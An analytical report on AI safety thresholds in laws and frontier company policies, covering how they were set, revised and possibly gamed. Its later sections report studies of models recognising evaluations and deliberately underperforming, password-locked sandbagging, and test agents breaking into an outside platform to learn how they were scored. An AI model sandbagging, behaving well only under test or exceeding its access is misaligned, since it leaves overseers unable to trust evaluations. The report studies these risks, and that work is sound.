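The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer must then test the model for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission may also designate models below the threshold as carrying systemic risk, or change the threshold.

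A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it is trained on). Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the European threshold.

The legislators said they chose compute because it is one of the available approximations of a model's capabilities. They called the threshold initial and expected to adjust it as technology changed. The Commission explained in December 2023 that the threshold captured the most advanced models at the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, whose capabilities nobody yet understood well.

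President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its threshold ten times higher. Developers had to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if they trained it mainly on biological sequences. The order gave no reason for either number, and both were to apply only until the Commerce Department replaced them. No publicly known model had reached 10²⁶ at the time. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's legislators used 10²⁶ again in SB 53, a frontier AI law they passed that September. By then at least one model, xAI's Grok 3, had probably crossed the threshold.

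The European threshold at first covered only one or two models, but by June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 above it. No exact count exists today because developers seldom publish their training compute. But the largest training runs had been growing four- or fivefold a year, fast enough to close a tenfold gap in about a year and a half, so the leading companies' main models are now very probably above both thresholds.

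### Revenue and catastrophe

California added a revenue condition, so a developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations must publish a full safety framework only if it and its affiliates take in more than $500 million a year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold. The version its legislature first passed applied instead to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute.

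Revenue shows whether a company can afford to comply, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous the company's models are. A start-up with rich investors and few customers could train a model as large as anyone's while its revenue stayed below $500 million. It would still have some duties in California, but not the main one.

Both states also had to define the harm they were worried about. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) summarises both laws as defining a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. New York's legislature first chose 100 people, then adopted California's figure. The definition sets how severe the harm must be but not how likely it must be, so it is only half of a risk threshold. Developers often have much larger events in mind.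 For example, Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19, which killed millions.

### The wording of three company policies

Anthropic's current policy is version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July. OpenAI still applies version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has two levels, High and Critical. It announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. The table uses version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, which is also the version Anterola and colleagues compared in July 2026.

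| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training | High: meaningful help to novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | Help to people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
| New biological weapons | Replaces the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the work without people | No separate threshold |
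| Cyberattacks | None | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the finding and use of important flaws. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| AI research | Replaces all research staff at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in pace | High: like giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer. Critical: fully automated research, or progress at five times the pace of 2024 | AI progress speeds up substantially, or a model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI at similar cost |

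The biology thresholds look alike but compare a model's help with different baselines. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, Anthropic's baseline for new weapons is a world with only the best models of 2023, and Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI.

OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's describes how much harm would follow. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore meet OpenAI's High threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's. A model that automates attacks but is available only to a few vetted defenders might be an example. Anthropic said in its earlier policy that the right cyber threshold was not yet clear. It dropped the category in February 2026 without settling the question, though it still tests for cyber abilities.

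### The reasons developers give

All three companies explain their choice of dangers better than their choice of levels. OpenAI describes High as ability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical as ability that could open unprecedented ones. This explains why there are two levels, but not how much help to a novice counts as "meaningful". Google DeepMind sets each level at the minimum set of abilities required in its threat models.

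Anthropic explains its threshold on AI research most fully. Faster research could bring all the other dangers sooner, models are already strong at research, and testing them on it is comparatively practical. The company also defines "double" with unusual care. If larger training runs and better algorithms normally make models the equivalent of 9 times bigger each year, doubling the pace means two years of progress in one, or 81 times. At one and a half times the normal pace, the figure would be 27. Anthropic gives no reason for preferring 81 to 27, although it suggests that earlier thresholds with milder consequences might be sensible.

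The companies also differ in how they judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will be decisive. It relies on written risk assessments, which its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve. Google DeepMind uses early-warning tests meant to trigger an alert before a model reaches the threshold. OpenAI uses expert assessments and tests with numeric cutoffs that it calls indicative. An internal safety group then makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide.

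### From words to a score

A system card is the report a developer publishes on a new model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) lets readers follow a threshold from its wording to a ruling.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it would give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI can't test this by having novices build weapons, so it tests the model on what it assumes is a main obstacle for them: laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and the tacit knowledge that people pick up only by doing the work. As part of its evidence, it gives the model four sets of questions on these skills and compares the scores with those of human experts.

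| Test | Questions | Indicative line | Basis of the line | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 80th-percentile expert, estimated from 36 | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published lab protocols | 108 | 54% | 80th-percentile expert of 19 | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | Most common expert answers | 63.3% | 90.0% |
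| Unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 80th-percentile expert of 12 | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous questions, which can make them look less able than they are, so it counts each refusal as a correct answer. Astra scores above the line on tacit knowledge only with this adjustment. OpenAI concluded that Astra had passed three of the four tests and, as a precaution, treated it as High, although it suspects that two of those three have become too easy to be useful. It said that laboratory studies with human participants could still change the conclusion.

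The threshold's wording doesn't imply a cutoff at the 80th percentile, or any comparison with experts. A model might outscore most virologists on written questions and still not enable a novice to do the lab work. The samples are also small, and with 12 experts, the 80th percentile depends on the scores of two or three people. Similarly, the Basel working group's choice of percentile depended on how few observations it had.

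For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI assumes that designing a new pathogen is one of the main obstacles. It set threshold scores for four prediction tasks that stand in for parts of that work. In one, the model predicts how single changes to a human protein affect its function. In another, it ranks how well three bat coronaviruses enter cells through the receptors of 35 mammals. OpenAI found it difficult to say what score would indicate danger. It based three of the thresholds on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and also used a statistical baseline for one of them. It calls this approach preliminary. The threshold on the coronavirus task is 0.75, and the better of two Astra versions scored 0.45. Astra scored below the threshold on all four tasks, so OpenAI classified it as below Critical.

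### A ruling without a passing score

OpenAI's ruling on cyberattacks depended much more on expert judgement. Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI thought the model might have seen some of the answers in training. It built a new version of the test from recently disclosed flaws, and its own experts watched the model work on real software without helping it. Astra broke into a web browser after 29 hours. The experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the normal protections, so they had the model try the official release, which it broke into after another 12 hours. It also gained control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

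On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra*, it had concluded that Astra met the threshold.

The same evidence could have supported a different decision. The threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI described expert-led tests on two. Irregular, an outside security lab, found that Astra solved 86 of its 226 hacking challenges, up from 34 for the previous model, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, even though it required stronger safeguards and delayed parts of Astra's development.

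OpenAI decided that Astra had not reached the High threshold for AI research. The model scored 78 percent on a set of 41 real bugs that had taken the company's researchers hours or days to fix, which was still below the indicative line. As quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the High threshold concerns the model's effect on every researcher at the company. Fixing bugs is only part of a researcher's work, so the test score is a fairly indirect measure of that effect.

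### What the twelve policies share

METR's survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, gives the full count.

| Element | Policies with it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Accountability measures | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Timing or frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
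| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that draws out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA have no capability thresholds. Magic and xAI have them but do not commit to drawing out a model's full abilities in testing, and METR notes that these two rely more than most on numeric benchmarks. A precise threshold offers little protection if weak testing keeps a model's score below it.

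The count records whether a policy includes an element, not how strict that element is. Of the nine policies with capability thresholds, Meta's applies to models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model might not count if a rival's gave the same help. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, asks whether a model could enable someone with only introductory biology to develop a weapon. Microsoft grades models on four levels, from low to critical.

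Anterola and colleagues write that companies have set their thresholds "in an ad hoc manner, with limited justification". This is a premise of their case for common thresholds based on expected harm, and they did not measure how much justification each company gives. The reasons companies publish support the claim about threshold levels, but less so about the choice of dangers, because the policies do explain how a model might lead to a catastrophe. The paper also complains that outsiders often cannot check whether a model has crossed a threshold because the tests are private. This is only partly true of OpenAI, which publishes many scores and thresholds but uses unpublished data in several tests so that models cannot learn the answers in advance.

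### What experts wanted

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, published by the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts how such thresholds should work. They invited 268 members of an expert network run by the OECD and 111 other AI researchers, and 166 of these 379 people took part in September and October 2024. Participants rated their agreement with 98 statements on a five-point scale. They could skip any statement, and about 160 responded to the opening ones and about 113 to the last ones. The public could also send in comments.

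Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They wanted thresholds to be justified, verifiable by outsiders and enforceable by governments. They also wanted different kinds of threshold for different purposes, and expected companies to disclose any breach. Many saw conflicts of interest as a problem, since a company that wants to stay below its own limit may underestimate a risk, deliberately or not.

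Participants disagreed about how to justify any particular threshold and how many levels there should be. Supporters of compute thresholds liked that outsiders can check them, while critics expected developers to game them. But participants widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a model's risk is unacceptable. The European and Californian laws are consistent with that, since both use compute to decide which models need closer attention.

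The survey is limited evidence because more than half of those invited did not take part, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that asking so many questions about thresholds may have implied that thresholds are desirable. Some participants questioned whether thresholds suit AI. The survey also predates the current policies, so it records what experts wanted but not how they would judge what companies then wrote. Still, participants wanted several groups to set thresholds, whereas each of the three companies sets its own.

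### Did developers and legislators norm?

Posner's evidence for norming in banking was that nearly all banks already met each new minimum when regulators adopted it. The equivalent evidence for AI is where existing models stood relative to each threshold when it was set.

| Threshold | Drawn | Existing models at the time | First crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order, 10²⁶ operations | October 2023 | None known above it | Probably early 2025 |
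| EU, 10²⁵ operations | December 2023 | GPT-4 above it, probably Gemini too | Already crossed |
| California, 10²⁶ operations | September 2025 | At least one probably above it | Already crossed |
| Anthropic, third safety level | September 2023 | Its own models below | May 2025, as a precaution |
| OpenAI, High biology | April 2025 | Close to it | July 2025, as a precaution |
| OpenAI, High cyber | April 2025 | Below | February 2026 |
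| OpenAI, Critical cyber | April 2025 | Below | September 2026 |
| OpenAI, High AI research | April 2025 | Below | Not reached by Astra |

(OpenAI's dates refer to the current version of its framework. The EU's is the date of the political agreement on the act.)

Every company threshold in the table was above the developer's own models when it was written, so none immediately required new safeguards. In banking, this would be strong evidence of norming, but it is weaker evidence here because a frontier safety policy is supposed to describe dangers before models reach them. A developer that had studied only attackers, and not its own models, would also have set thresholds above the models of 2023. OpenAI emphasizes that it first published its framework "well before models approached" the levels of Astra.

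The High threshold for biology is the least clear case. OpenAI had already judged some of its models to be "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices before it adopted the current wording. But it expected to cross the threshold within months, so it is unlikely to have wanted an easy one.

How each threshold's level was set is better evidence of norming than where models stood. Basel's 8 percent came from the range of ratios that banks already had. The biology thresholds start from what an attacker lacks, so their wording shows little sign of norming. But when OpenAI turns that wording into a passing score, it bases the level on the existing performance of human experts. That score, the 80th percentile, compares a model with scientists but doesn't measure how much a novice gains from it.

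The compute thresholds look more like norming. The European threshold was just below the compute used for the largest models at the time, so it covered only the leading developers. The American threshold was above all known models, so it imposed no costs at first. Masur and Posner describe a similar political advantage in rules that most firms already meet, though there is no direct evidence that it motivated the American order. Neither threshold came with an estimate of how much computation makes a model dangerous.

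A European code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, explicitly links thresholds to existing models. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, signatories must define at least one level of risk that their model has not reached. A developer whose model reaches its highest level must then add another. There is thus always a next point at which to stop and check, but the newest model's abilities help determine where the top level is set.

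The clearest example of norming is the requirement to have thresholds at all. GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the AI Act. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, explain in it how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, and comply with it. The leading American developers already published such frameworks, and the law lets each company set the levels of its own capability thresholds. As with bank minimums that nearly every bank already met, the requirement can still matter later, because it stops a developer from abandoning its framework altogether.

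## Have AI thresholds been gamed, moved or waived?

A law that requires a developer to keep a safety framework still lets the developer rewrite it. Anthropic has moved its thresholds, and its changelog records many of the changes. The evidence that it did so to avoid a consequence is only suggestive and rests mostly on timing. Experiments show that, under artificial conditions, some AI models can recognise tests and fail them on purpose. The clearest case of a company designing a product to sit just below a limit involves computer chips. A developer could do the same with an AI model, but for now that is only a possibility.

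### Anthropic's first revisions

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, required the company to retest its models after three months of further improvements, or sooner if their effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold. The tests also had to leave a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute.

A year later, Anthropic reported that it had fallen short of this policy in several small ways. It finished one round of tests three days late. In one field, it did not design the tests to establish the sixfold margin. Some tests also lacked basic techniques for eliciting what a model can do, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company judged the resulting risk minimal.

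In version 2.0 of the policy, published in the same month, Anthropic relaxed both requirements it had missed, extending the testing interval to six months and dropping the fixed margin. It said that frequent deadlines had led to rushed tests and that the science was too immature to determine how large a margin should be. These are respectable reasons, and outsiders might never have learned of the lapses if the company had not disclosed them.

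| Version | Main changes | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Longer testing interval, no fixed margin, new threshold for AI research | Mixed |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes, but no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard excludes more kinds of insider | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No commitment to pause, costliest safeguards become recommendations, regular risk reports | Looser on safeguards, stricter on disclosure |
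| 3.1, April 2026 | AI research threshold refers to the pace of progress, not researchers' productivity | Looser than one reading of the old text |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The company's oversight trust can request outside reviews | Stricter |
| 3.4, July 2026 | AI research threshold excludes AI help that only keeps progress from slowing | Looser |

### The security standard of May 2025

Anthropic's third safety level includes a security standard meant to prevent the theft of a model's weights. The standard already didn't require protection against the most sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic also dropped the requirement for all other sophisticated insiders and all other insiders compromised by a state. Eight days later, the company activated the third level for a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold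 for biological weapons.

Anthropic argued that the excluded insiders mattered little to these dangers. It said the biological threat involved large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) was more likely to allow this than theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights, and that the danger from automated AI research came from models sabotaging work inside the company, which requires no theft.

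The argument about biology has a gap, since one insider who posted the weights online would give everyone a model without safeguards. The timing also looks bad, because Anthropic narrowed the standard just before having to meet it. But Anthropic then took on the third level's requirements without proof that its model had crossed the threshold. A company trying to avoid the threshold could have cited that uncertainty as a reason to wait.

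### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 removed that language and separated the company's own plans from its recommendations to the industry. Protecting model weights from theft by governments, for example, became a recommendation. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had in place.

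Anthropic gave several reasons. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. It had supported a long laboratory trial on biological risk, for instance, but by the time such studies ended, more powerful models were available. Governments had also moved slowly. Some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve, and RAND, an American research organisation, had called the highest security level it defines "currently not possible".

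The company had left its fourth and fifth safety levels largely undefined, so it could have made them easy to meet. It said this would have undermined the policy's purpose, and instead rewrote the policy openly before its models reached those levels.

GovAI researchers Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund at first reacted negatively, mainly because dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more favorable after comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and either fallen behind when it had to pause or invoked an exception. They thought honestly dropping the commitment was better than making a promise the company would not keep, and they valued the new risk reports. They still worried that other developers would copy the weaker commitments without the added disclosure, and that Anthropic would largely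 be assessing its own work.

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since the admission could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Banks had the same kind of incentive to report lower risk. Making the consequences milder weakens that incentive, but it also means that crossing a threshold leads to less action.

Critics complained that Anthropic had not corrected the impression that it would pause regardless, even though a footnote to its commitment had always included an exception. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects developers to modify a threshold whenever crossing it looks harmless, and thinks they should honour it anyway, even if that sometimes means adopting unnecessary safeguards. The argument for this is that a developer who waives a threshold when the danger seems small gives nobody a reason to expect different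 behaviour when the danger is large.

Anthropic's change to its AI research thresholds is the strongest evidence for this criticism. Until February 2026 it had two, and a model would cross the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have had to show how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February the company said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later it dropped that threshold and kept the higher one.

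Anthropic preserved part of the consequence. On 10 February it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and it had already promised similar reports on its more capable future models. The new risk reports cover some of the same ground. But Anthropic still removed a threshold after finding it hard to say that its model was below it.

Anthropic's removal of cyberattacks from its policy in version 3.0 is a weaker example. GovAI notes that they were never a formal category, only an ability under "active assessment". Anthropic did not explain the change, and GovAI suggests that the company may have come to think a cyberattack was unlikely to be catastrophic.

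### Has AI progress doubled in pace?

Anthropic's remaining AI research threshold has been hard to define. In February 2026 it covered a model that could compress two years of earlier AI progress into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic said it meant doubling the pace of AI progress, and called the change a clarification.

The two readings set very different thresholds. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and the computing power for their experiments contribute equally to finding better algorithms. The rate of discovery then grows with the square root of labour, so doubling researchers' productivity speeds up discovery only about 1.4 times. Cotra estimates that discoveries would have to come two to three times as fast for overall progress to double, because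 training compute also contributes to progress and isn't growing any faster. That would take four to nine times as much labour, and more as the easy ideas ran out. Anthropic would have crossed the threshold much earlier under the first reading than under the second.

On 8 July Anthropic revised the threshold again. Under the revision, AI tools that only kept progress from slowing would not cross the threshold, however large their contribution. The company said it wanted to detect the start of rapid AI self-improvement, and that a steady pace of progress would be weak evidence of this. The change makes sense given that aim. It also took effect a week before 15 July, the date for which Anthropic next assessed its models.

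The resulting report, published in August, said that AI was speeding up progress by less than a factor of two. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic was less confident than before that it was below the threshold. The private version conveyed more doubt. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

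The evaluator METR read the private version and calculated from one of its indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

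Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. So the figure doesn't show that Anthropic reported the wrong side of the threshold, but the public learned much less from "less than two" than it would have from "roughly two". Outsiders also can't check the judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said publishing it could help other developers move faster.

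Cotra, who works at METR, concluded in early November that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, though this was a personal view formed without seeing the redacted evidence. A few days later Anthropic declared the threshold met, which counts against the idea that it was simply avoiding the admission. But the admission had also come to require less of the company. The policy's plan for this threshold includes security research, extensive logging of AI development and tests of the models' behaviour. It requires an outside review if Anthropic heavily redacts its next risk report. It doesn't require a pause unless Anthropic has a clear lead or its competitors have stronger protections.

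Anthropic then did more than that plan required. Eadicicco reported that the company paused general release and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay with the pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects stopping AI development altogether but calls for laws to slow it, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

### Safeguards that depend on competitors

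A developer can also waive a threshold's consequences if its policy makes an exception based on what competitors do. Anthropic's original exception applied only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was close to causing a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 of its policy broadened the exception to cover any competitor that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

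Under the current policy, Anthropic instead starts from a lower level of protection and promises more in certain circumstances. If it has a clear lead in highly capable models, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If all its main competitors can make such a case, it will delay until its protections are at least as good as theirs. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay development.

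OpenAI's policy resembles Anthropic's older exception. In its current framework, adopted in April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment and to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Google DeepMind says in its framework that its measures will protect society effectively only if other organisations provide similar protection. Meta's "uniquely enable" condition also depends on what rivals' models can do.

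This reasoning is partly sound, because if a rival's model already gives novices the same help with a weapon, one company's refusal may protect few people. Developers use "marginal risk" to mean the risk a model adds to what is already available. But several developers can each find their own marginal risk small while the total risk keeps rising. Each can also promise better safeguards only if the others adopt them first, which lets all of them keep their promises without improving their safeguards.

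As a check on this argument, Anthropic now requires both its board and its oversight trust to approve the risk report if marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed. In that case, the company must also describe what it has done to promote regulation. The exceptions show only that developers have allowed themselves to loosen their safeguards. Anthropic rewrote its policy before it reached the levels at which it expected to need an exception.

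A safeguard can also fail without anyone deciding to waive it. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points to an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, automated filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic, which hadn't noticed the gap earlier, disclosed it in that report. The biology threshold had triggered the right protection, but part of that protection was missing during the gap.

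### Chips built to fit a limit

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it both exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing power. The measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each value it processes. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit values, so it scores 4,992.

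Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 with slower connections. It later did the same with the newer H100.

| Chip | Processing score | Connection speed (gigabytes a second) | Licence needed under the 2022 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No |

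Nvidia broke no rule and said openly that the A800 met the government's test. Because a chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, Nvidia could reduce whichever feature its customers would miss least. The H800's processing score was more than three times the rule's threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 H800s.

The Commerce Department revised the rule in October 2023. It dropped the condition on connection speed and added limits on processing power per unit of chip area, so both modified chips needed a licence. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368, against a new threshold of 2,400. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular threshold, she would restrict the chip the next day. The government required a licence for the H20 in April 2025 but agreed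 that summer to allow sales again.

Developers could try something similar with the compute thresholds in AI laws. A developer might stop training just below 10²⁵ operations, or use a large model's answers to train a smaller one below the threshold. This would be much harder to detect than bunching among banks, because few developers train models this large and they seldom publish how much compute they used.

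A model can fall below the threshold without its developer trying to avoid it. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each token, so the usual formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold. A shortage of chips and an efficient design explain that figure at least as well as a wish to avoid European law. Any bunching by the leading companies would have to involve their smaller models, since their main ones are very probably above the threshold.

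### Tests that understate what a model can do

A developer can stay under a threshold without moving it if its tests understate a model's capabilities. This can happen through haste or poor elicitation, as in Anthropic's early tests. Leaving the tests weak on purpose would be gaming, but outsiders would see the same low score in either case.

METR has twice agreed with Anthropic that a risk was low while criticising the evidence for that conclusion. In May, METR (2026) said the company's first risk report did not contain enough evidence to show that the danger from automated research was very low. METR accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests.

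In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined the risk that Anthropic's models might act against the company's interests (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version of the report also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

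A model that can tell when it is being tested could also distort the results by behaving well only then. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models a mix of transcripts from tests and from real use. Given a random transcript of each kind, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people.

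Besides recognising tests, models have failed them on purpose. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke, Schoen and colleagues (2024) gave models an arithmetic test and a document stating that researchers would remove the mathematical skill of any model that scored above 50 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 99 to 34 percent. The experimenters had placed the incentive where the model would find it, so the result shows that a model can deliberately underperform, but not how often it would do so in an ordinary safety test.

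Agents have also tried to find out how they are scored without researchers planting such an incentive. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists related problems among its limitations: the company's models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

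A company could even train a model to hide an ability. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues trained models to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects unless the prompt contained a password. This shows that the method is feasible, but it isn't evidence that any developer has used it. If one did, the deception would still be the company's, as when a bank chooses a model that understates the risk of its loans. An auditor with access to the training records and staff would have a reasonable chance of finding out.

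Finance has no equivalent of an AI model that underperforms on a test without its developer's knowledge. Bankers can misstate the risk of a loan, but the loan doesn't change when an examiner looks at it. An AI model might behave differently when tested, and a company could then report a misleading score in good faith. An independent evaluator would remove the company's conflict of interest, but the model might recognise the evaluator's tests too.

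## Where does the comparison between banks and AI developers fail?

Banks and AI developers differ in ways that affect what a threshold can do, even apart from the problem of models that recognise tests. Some lessons from finance still apply, and these differences make a few of them more important.

### Protection and hazard

A capital ratio measures a bank's protection against losses, so banks try to stay above the threshold, and a well-run bank can do so for a century. Capability thresholds measure a hazard that AI developers compete to increase, because they sell capability. Unless progress stops, their models will cross every threshold anyone sets. Within 18 months of adopting the current wording of the four thresholds listed earlier, OpenAI treated its models as having crossed three of them.

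A developer's safeguards are therefore the closest equivalent of a bank's capital, and capability corresponds to risk-weighted assets. Under the 8 percent rule, a bank that doubles its risk-weighted assets needs twice the capital, however large it becomes. This feature is worth copying, because an AI policy with safeguards for two levels of capability has no requirement for a third until someone writes one.

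However, safeguards are less versatile than capital. A dollar of capital absorbs a loss from fraud just as well as a loss on a mortgage, but a filter that blocks questions about viruses does nothing to stop a model from sabotaging its developer's research.

### Capability has no unit

Bank capital is measured in money. Banks have stretched the definition of capital, but an auditor who disagrees with a bank's figure can recalculate it. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, points out that auditors have no comparable calculation to check for AI capability. Developers infer capability from tests, and each result applies to one version of a model in one setting. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends new tests whenever a developer materially changes a model's training data, available tools or release method.

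A developer that has kept an old model can run a new test on it, which would show how much of a change in scores comes from the model and how much from the test. Bank regulators who redefine capital can publish the old and new ratios side by side, but they cannot re-examine a bank as it was in 1961.

### Curing a breach

The small bank that fell to 6.9 percent could repair its ratio by raising about $640,000. A developer can similarly add protections before it releases a model. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic's pause was meant to give researchers time to develop new protections, and that it might last longer if Amodei was not satisfied with progress by January.

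After release, a company that runs the model on its own servers can still restrict or withdraw it. If it has published the weights, anyone may have kept a copy. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore warns developers against approving an open release on the grounds that it is only slightly riskier than their previous one, since they cannot take back any of these releases.

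Mehta adds that a central bank can lend to banks in a panic, but nobody has an equivalent remedy once a misaligned system (one that pursues goals its developer did not intend) has spread. When American supervisors acted too late, banks could refill the deposit insurance fund. A threshold for publishing weights has to take effect before release, with enough margin to cover whatever users might later add to the model.

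### No record of catastrophes

The Basel working group considered 200 to 600 observations per country a small sample. There have been no AI catastrophes to observe, and a few years without one are very weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of a catastrophe were the same every year, three years without one would rule out only yearly chances above 63 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Ruling out a yearly chance above 1 percent would take about 300 years without a catastrophe.

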